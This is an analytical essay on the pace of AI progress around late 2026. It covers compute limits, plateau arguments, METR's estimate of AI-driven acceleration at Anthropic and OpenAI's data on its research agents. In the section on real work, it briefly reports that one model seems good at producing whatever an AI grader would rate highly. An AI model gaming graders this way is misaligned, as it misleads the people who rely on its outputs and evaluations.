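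Money has not been a limit so far. Todd found that the frontier companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, at least as fast as training compute. But funding will get harder. If a frontier model costs $3 billion today and the cost triples every year, one will cost $243 billion in four years. Investors might pay that if revenue keeps multiplying, but no company can grow several-fold a year for long once its customers are spending a noticeable share of their income on its products.

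These limits would slow progress gradually. Under the scaling law, gains depend on the logarithm of compute, so if compute growth drops from fourfold a year to twofold, the yearly gains from compute are halved. More efficient training methods could make up the difference, but researchers need compute for the experiments that discover them. Supply limits are probably the best reason to expect slower progress around 2030. They give little reason to expect a slowdown in 2027, because developers have already ordered much of the hardware for that year.

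### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. In his view, they learn how people write about the world without learning a model of the world itself, so they cannot plan reliably or predict the results of physical actions.

One of his arguments leads to a testable prediction. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer off course. If these mistakes are independent and the model cannot recover from them, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This kind of model should therefore fail almost every time at long enough tasks.

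Reasoning models weaken the assumption that a model can't recover, because RL rewards them for noticing and fixing their own mistakes. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also don't fit a constant rate of fatal errors. The model succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. At a constant error rate, it would succeed on only 10% of 16-hour tasks, but METR's fitted curve gives about 33%. This comparison isn't decisive, because mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length would also flatten the curve. The growth of the time horizon from minutes to many hours is harder to reconcile with LeCun's conclusion, because it means the effective error rate has fallen greatly without a change in the basic design.

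Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that much of the progress in early 2026 probably came from adding symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, rather than from making models larger. He takes this as support for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, not as evidence that another trillion dollars of scaling would continue the trend.

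GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same puzzle games, so harnesses do matter. But Marcus was writing in May 2026, before OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which were measured without any tools. Those losses fell fastest in the months he was discussing. So OpenAI's models themselves were improving, though the losses don't show how much of the improvement in finished products came from the models. For forecasting the frontier, it may not matter much whether the gains come from the model or its tools, as long as both keep improving.

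LeCun and Marcus mainly make claims about where progress with language models will end, which people often mistake for claims about its present speed. The end point and the present speed are nearly independent. Suppose the time horizon follows an S-curve, doubling every four months at first and levelling off at some maximum. When models reach a tenth of that maximum, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, a change too small to detect in METR's data. About thirteen months later they reach half the maximum, and growth has slowed by half. A critic can therefore be right about the maximum even if growth looks exponential until about a year before the growth rate has halved. So the fast progress of 2025 and 2026 refutes the claim that language models had already stopped improving, but it cannot show that they will reach human-level intelligence.

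### How earlier plateau claims turned out

| Claim | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" (Marcus) | 2022 | GPT-4 came out a year later, and the top ECI score rose another 40 points by September 2026 |
| Larger pretraining runs no longer pay | Late 2024 | OpenAI's losses stayed nearly flat until 2026, then fell quickly. Reasoning models kept the frontier rising in between |
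| Reasoning gains could slow within a year (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | The frontier kept its pace, though the contribution of RL may have shrunk |
| GPT-5 shows that progress has levelled off | August 2025 | The top ECI score rose 16 points in the next thirteen months |
| Growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 | Early 2026 | No sign of it by November 2026 |

Marcus says that his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling, not about AI progress as a whole. That narrower claim held up better, since OpenAI's base models stagnated between 2023 and 2025 and the gains came from methods other than scaling up pretraining.

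Most of these claims went wrong in the same way. People identified an input with diminishing returns, often correctly, and assumed frontier progress would slow too. They underestimated how quickly developers would shift compute to something else. When pretraining stalled, developers turned to RL, and pretraining picked up again around the time the gains from RL were supposed to run out.

This record is a good reason to distrust a forecast based on a single training method, but a weaker reason to dismiss the argument from supply, because developers could switch methods only while their stock of chips was growing. If compute grows more slowly, progress will depend on how quickly researchers, or AI systems working for them, can find training methods that get more out of each chip.

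## Is AI speeding up AI research?

Researchers at AI companies already use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If better models make researchers more productive, and more productive researchers build better models, the pace of progress could keep rising instead of rising only once. This feedback loop is the main reason to expect continuing acceleration.

### The feedback loop

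AI can help build better AI without setting off a runaway process, because improvements also become harder to find. A simple growth equation includes both effects:

*g* = *c* · *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and *g* is the growth rate of *A*. *R* is the amount of research the developer does, and *c* is a constant. λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of discoveries. β (beta) sets how quickly progress slows as researchers use up the easy ideas.

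Suppose better software also increases the amount of research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*^φ. The growth rate then depends on *A*^(λφ − β), and the strength of the loop is:

*r* = λφ/β

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, unless something else grows. Above 1, each improvement helps research more than the loss of easy ideas hurts it. The table shows how long successive doublings of *A* take if the first takes a year, β is 1, and the developer never adds staff or chips.

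| Loop strength *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With *r* at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into three and a half years. Some limit outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, would slow them before then.

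In practice, developers also hire people and buy chips, so progress continues even if the feedback loop is weak. If these other inputs grow steadily, the growth rate settles at 1/(1 − *r*) times what it would be without feedback. With an *r* of 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there. So even proof that AI had doubled a company's pace would not show that its progress would keep accelerating.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to *r*, then *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback raises the long-run pace of software progress by only 11% to 25%. Six weeks later, METR published an estimate for Anthropic that is hard to reconcile with a loop that weak.

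### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

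METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. That range is an informal judgement from a team whose members partly disagreed, though several accounts present it as a formal range and Zvi calls it a confidence interval.

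The statistical estimate is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rate increased from roughly 15 points a year to 29.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the analysts' choices matter at least as much as the noise in the scores.

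METR's researchers had not expected this result. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, includes their reasoning. They thought that because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the team changed their minds after seeing internal data that went well beyond the chart. That is some evidence for the result, since their original expectation was well reasoned.

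### Compute, and the share due to AI

METR says it is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It had figures for the compute used in each area of training, so it could check this. Compute may still account for a large part of Anthropic's progress, but if it grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it can't explain why the pace changed.

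The finding also covers only training compute. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and faster growth in the supply of chips for experiments could speed up research even if training compute kept growing at the same rate.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

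AI contributes mostly by assisting researchers. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase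 the risks METR is worried about.

The redactions make the causal claim harder to check than the measurement. The public report charts the AECI scores, so outsiders can redraw the chart and fit their own lines. They can't check the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for it are redacted. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay, noticed that the public report quotes an Anthropic researcher who favours a non-AI factor as the explanation, but the factor is blacked out.

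It's unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But AI-driven progress also counts towards a threshold in its safety policy, and its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could reduce its future access to companies, which gives it a reason for caution. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

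### Counting only public models

METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own recent ones mainly because it includes newer models that the company hasn't released.

| Source | Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AECI, pace changes at Opus 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AECI, pace changes at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic's own estimate | At least 1.5 |
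| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5, autumn 2026 | AECI, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026 | AECI, with the newest internal models | 1.9 |
| METR, November 2026 | Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The April figures are weak evidence of a new trend because they rest on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had just come out. Moving the assumed turning point by a single release more than doubled the estimated speed-up.

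The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 in the last three Anthropic-only estimates is much more likely to reflect the change in which models were counted than an acceleration in progress. The three estimates came within about six weeks, and each is an average over the whole period since late 2025. For an average of 1.5 over 46 weeks to become 1.9 over 52, progress in the last six weeks would have to have been about five times as fast as the pace before late 2025.

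Zvi relies on the unreleased models to argue against a one-off step at Mythos. However, dprkay calculates that two of them scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

The comparison also depends on dating every model the same way. If analysts dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, and releases usually came two months after training ended, then a gap of twelve months on the chart would really be fourteen. Correcting for this would reduce a speed-up of 1.9 to about 1.6.

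Epoch's public index shows no acceleration over roughly the same periods. Its highest score rose about 17 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and has risen slightly more slowly since. The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured for public models also show no clear change in trend since early 2025. These results don't contradict METR's, since Anthropic started behind the frontier, but they mean that the evidence for an acceleration in late 2026 comes almost entirely from inside Anthropic.

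### A jump at Mythos

Mythos Preview put Anthropic's index about four months ahead of its trend, or roughly 5 points at the old pace of about 15 AECI points a year. Over the year to October 2026, the index rose about 14 points more than it would have at the old pace. Without the Mythos jump, it would still have risen about 9 points more, which is about 1.6 times the old pace.

So the jump was much too small to explain the whole acceleration, but it could account for more than a third of it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) got almost the same answer by fitting lines to the points on METR's chart. With a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, the new slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio is 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model.

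Anthropic said in April that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified behind Mythos Preview to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This fits METR's view that non-AI causes mattered more early on, and is a good reason not to count the jump as evidence for the feedback loop.

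Mythos also belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Moving to a larger model raises scores once, and Anthropic would have to increase the size again to get the same benefit. METR's finding about compute makes model size a less plausible explanation for the whole year's gains, but doesn't quite rule it out for the jump at Mythos. dprkay suggests that Mythos could have used as much compute as the trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used considerably less. Compute would then have grown at its usual rate over the year, but Mythos would still have used considerably more than the models released around it.

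The Opus models may also have had a temporary boost. On dprkay's chart, recent Opus models gain 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. At those rates Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, but its faster gains probably come from Anthropic training the newer Opus models partly on Mythos output. That source of improvement fades once Opus has caught up.

dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Five or six pace estimates from a handful of noisy scores can't confirm that.

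### A slow start and easy marking

A speed-up is the ratio of the recent pace to an earlier one, so a slow earlier period raises it just as fast recent progress does. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. On Epoch's scores, Anthropic's public models also improved slowly in the half-year before August 2025, and their recent pace is only 1.4 times their pace before that slowdown.

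The choice of baseline matters for Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company says in its share prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" it. If 2024 and 2025 were slow years, progress at twice their average rate would not necessarily meet the threshold.

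Including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up and make 1.4 the better guide. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, so including the rivals' models could hide a real change at Anthropic.

The tuning explanation works only if the amount of tuning or the mix of companies at the top has changed. If other companies had always tuned their models more by the same amount, their scores would be higher but would rise at the same rate. Anthropic may also have gained the full benefit of RL later than OpenAI, in which case comparing its new models with its earlier ones would overstate how much the whole field had sped up.

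Finally, the AECI measures performance on tasks that are easy to grade. If Anthropic focused more of its RL on such tasks in late 2025, the index would rise faster than the models' general usefulness. METR has warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to a news report carried by NewsBreak (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR also says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the scores of Anthropic's newest models less certain.

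METR's estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and evidence that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. But the details are not public, while most of the reasons for a lower estimate can be checked against public data. A reasonable outside estimate of the speed-up is probably somewhat below METR's central figure, perhaps 1.5 to 1.9, though METR saw far more evidence than outsiders did.

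### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra derives the researchers' speedup from the overall speedup in three steps.

Cotra first separates the contributions of software and compute. Suppose capability grows by 12 units a year, 8 from better software and 4 from more compute. To double that growth to 24 units while compute still adds 4, software would have to add 20, or 2.5 times as much as before. If software and compute had each contributed 6, software would have to add 18, or three times as much. Because AI's contribution is uncertain, she uses a range of two to three times.

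Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas function:

software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

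The result is very sensitive to the initial estimate of the speed-up. If AI has raised overall progress by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, software progress has risen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, and by Cotra's square rule, that takes only about three times as much labour. A modest disagreement about benchmark scores can therefore change the estimate of how fast Anthropic's researchers now work from three times their earlier speed to ten times.

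### What the staff report

In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system in October, employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the 12-fold figure surprisingly close to her tenfold estimate.

Infobae reports, however, that METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and one person's gains don't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. In a METR trial in 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as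 much.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for a fourfold gain and considers it very unlikely that the spring models were that useful. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do everything four times as fast without them, including meetings, thinking and writing. A gain defined this way is hard for employees to estimate, because someone who has just watched a model finish a week's programming in an afternoon is unlikely to take meetings into account.

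In April, Anthropic used a much less generous conversion. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff then reported. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. Either that estimate was too pessimistic, or progress has not quite doubled, or the polls are wrong by enough to explain the difference.

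### Code written and work led

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Cotra's method gives a rough estimate of how much the extra code could have raised productivity. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job, and AI didn't help with the other half. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight. If half the new code is padding, the researcher is only twice as productive. Under the rest of her method, these gains would make overall progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. This range is well below METR's estimate, but it describes the spring, before the internal models that METR examined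 existed, and leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis.

Tom's Hardware reports two other figures from Anthropic, both unaudited. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In a test where each new model tries to make training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times faster in April 2026. Any program that can run 52 times faster was very inefficient to begin with. Anthropic's real training code presumably isn't, so the same skill would speed it up far less.

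In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The figures come from Anthropic's automation index, which is intended to measure who leads the work and is based on ratings by the company's own models.

A doubling of speed would have to come largely from AI's help with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's researchers told METR. If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their former speed, the whole would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up would be smaller if some of the work Claude leads is extra, as it may be, and worth doing only because it now takes less effort.

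Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its internal research by mid-2027 and that this research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The index has risen very fast, but it measures a share, so it can't pass 100%, and the remaining tasks may be the ones models are worst at. A curve fitted to the index's first six months is therefore weak evidence of how long the last 25% will take.

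Anthropic's published view has been more cautious than its private one. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had lost some confidence in this judgement because its most concrete task tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private view. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and more likely too high than too low, but it also thought an overall effect above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

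### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra argues that a doubling is alarming mainly because it could compound. Better models should speed up researchers further, and those researchers should then build even better models. If that happens, she says, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

A simplified calculation shows how the time can be so short. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three months, and the time keeps halving. All the later steps together would take no more than one more year, however many there were.

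This requires a loop strength (*r*) above 1, and METR's estimate doesn't establish that. If AI alone has made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, software progress is 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. At a settled pace, that corresponds to an *r* of about 0.55 to 0.6. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, *r* is between 0.3 and 0.4. Both ranges are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate, but below 1.

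The pace may not have settled yet, however. A doubling by October could also be the early stage of a strong feedback loop that began only a few months ago and will make the pace much faster. A sudden wave of useful coding agents could instead produce a burst that fades as researchers use up the ideas the agents made feasible.

Naam expects something closer to the fading version. He grants that AI already helps improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. On this view, capability keeps rising with AI's help, but not at an ever-faster rate. He also says that the field needs better data and that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

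Cotra also thinks AI's help must grow just to sustain a faster pace. They differ on whether that help will grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, which favours Cotra. But METR isn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

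Naam made his calculation before METR's report, and his estimate of the loop's strength now looks too low, at least for Anthropic. His broader claim that the pace would not keep climbing has held up better. A jump and a steeper straight line fit the data in Anthropic's chart about as well as a curve that keeps bending upwards, and nobody outside the company can yet tell which is right.

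## Do benchmark gains appear in real work?

The ECI, Anthropic's index and METR's time horizon are all based on tests. If models improve much faster at tests than at the work people want done, a steep rise in any of these measures matters less than it appears to.

### Work without an answer key

Test writers have to specify the task, supply everything needed to do it and decide in advance what counts as success. Requests at work are usually vaguer. Someone who asks a colleague to find out why last night's training run failed expects them to know which logs matter, whom to ask and when to give up. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks, even within computer science.

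Agents do very well on real work when there are known answers to check their output against. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which research groups used coding agents to update ageing software. In one, a team rebuilt a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in the genome. On 10,000 fragments from yeast, the new program agreed with the old one more than 99.8% of the time. Another project merged 15 quality checks into a single program and cut the running time from 15.5 hours to 15 minutes.

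These results are useful, but the old genome program supplied the correct answers, which made the job nearly as easy to score as a benchmark. The agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically right, so the researchers spent much of their time checking it. A biologist would have to judge whether a disagreement on fewer than 20 fragments in 10,000 matters.

A team at Princeton and its partners tested AI agents on open-ended research questions with no answer key. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer them. The researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both.

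The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trials on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day. Their automated self-reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents added caveats and carried on. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the model-use budget unspent.

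Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But most of these faults were in deciding what to do next, which short tasks with fixed goals barely test. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design evaluations.

A model can also do well on benchmarks and still frustrate its users. GPT-6.2 Astra scores near the top of many benchmarks, yet Zvi reports that most feedback has been negative. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. Early complaints are not a representative sample, but Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

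### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

The most detailed public data on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. The study estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
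| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are less certain than a benchmark score. In an earlier version of the study, from September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether each task had succeeded, grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 out of 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded on 32 of the other 70, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The trend would still hold as long as the uncertain share, and the success rate within it, stayed about the same.

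The September figures also included successes that needed human help. A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November study, so trends are more reliable within one edition than across editions.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, and the others from OpenAI's own summary.

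| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest rate here is for a programming task, even though programming is supposed to be what these models do best. Code for running finished models is probably hard to write because it has to work inside a large existing system and stay fast and reliable. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

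With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can raise the average even if the models don't improve. The average success rate would be 36% if researchers gave agents one monitoring task for every four pieces of model-serving code, and 52% if they gave them equal numbers of each. OpenAI warns that its task mix has changed, and its September report suggests a shift toward tasks that agents do well. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work in the table with the highest success rates.

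That shift probably accounts for some of the rise, but not all of it. In March, the average for two- to four-hour tasks was 23%, lower than the latest rate for even the hardest kind of work in the table. The comparison is rough, because the rates by kind of work may cover tasks of other lengths. Researchers may also have been giving the models vaguer and harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide progress.

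How much time an agent saves depends on how often it succeeds and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one, and the researcher has to start again if the attempt has failed. At a 23% success rate, using the agent takes 3.3 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task without it. At 46% it takes 2.6 hours, and at 79% it takes 1.6. If checking takes two hours, the agent has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to save any time at all. A steady rise in the success rate can therefore make no practical difference for a long time and then suddenly start saving time.

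Errors in AI-generated work can also be found after publication. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that the day after OpenAI published its AI-generated mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

### Heavy use, and whose ideas

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. In October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400, up 62% from September, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. But running time and spending are inputs, and both increase even when an agent makes no progress.

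A survey of 101 staff gives a better idea of the benefit. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, a productivity gain of about 1.7 times per person. Anthropic's informal polls showed a far larger gain, of 12 times. However, the survey question was hypothetical, and a team that suddenly lost its agents would be worse off than one that had never relied on them.

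Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

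Interviewees also complained about the agents' poor research taste and "AI slop" that needed close review. One believed people were still better at judging ideas but had "no confidence" that this would last. These are recollections from a small group, so the change between two models could easily reflect who answered.

OpenAI also reports how fast its models are improving, using its own version of the ECI that combines public and internal tests. This index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, and OpenAI says its models score higher on its version. The difference between the two rates is well within the uncertainty of either trend.

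Agents' success rates on two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months and their running time grew elevenfold in five months, but OpenAI's index shows nothing close to a doubling in the pace of progress. An average since August 2025 could still hide a recent acceleration, because most of the growth in agent use came in the last few months. Agents' work may also take months to affect a finished model.

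### Are the time horizons wrong?

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He puts the time horizon on real tasks, at 80% success, at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR's hours gives about six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100, although its authors had expected a gap and have since revised their forecasts.

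Part of the gap may exist because METR times generally skilled programmers instead of experts in the field. If experts were ten times faster, the most Naam allows for, a gap of 33 to 41 times would shrink to three or four times. With the horizon doubling every four months, the remaining gap equals seven or eight months of progress.

The 80% standard is also very sensitive to requests that are too ambiguous or broken for anyone to complete. On a success curve as flat as OpenAI's October rates imply, the measured 80% horizon will be almost three times too short if 10% of requests are like this, and eight times too short if 15% are. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such requests and for faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. But the exact ratio of 33 depends a good deal on the adjustment.

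A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about twenty months but improve at the same rate. Even a gap that large would not show that real-world progress is slow if it stayed constant. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

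OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's formula to each month's two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

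Naam's slowdown appears in the 80% time horizon but mostly disappears in the 50% horizon. The agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. For the same 50% horizon, a flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon. Doubling every five months is somewhat slower than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, but faster than the older trend of seven months.

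The 80% row is much less reliable, because the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed. Naam's estimate uses more of OpenAI's data, so it deserves more weight than this one. But four months is only about one doubling on the benchmark trend, which is very little time to establish that two trends are diverging.

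The comparison is also harder because OpenAI's workload changes, whereas METR uses the same suite for every model it compares. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length accounts for the longer ones, but a vague three-hour task is harder than a clear one. If the three-hour tasks in October were vaguer than those in March, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. If more of them were monitoring tasks, the success rates overstate the improvement.

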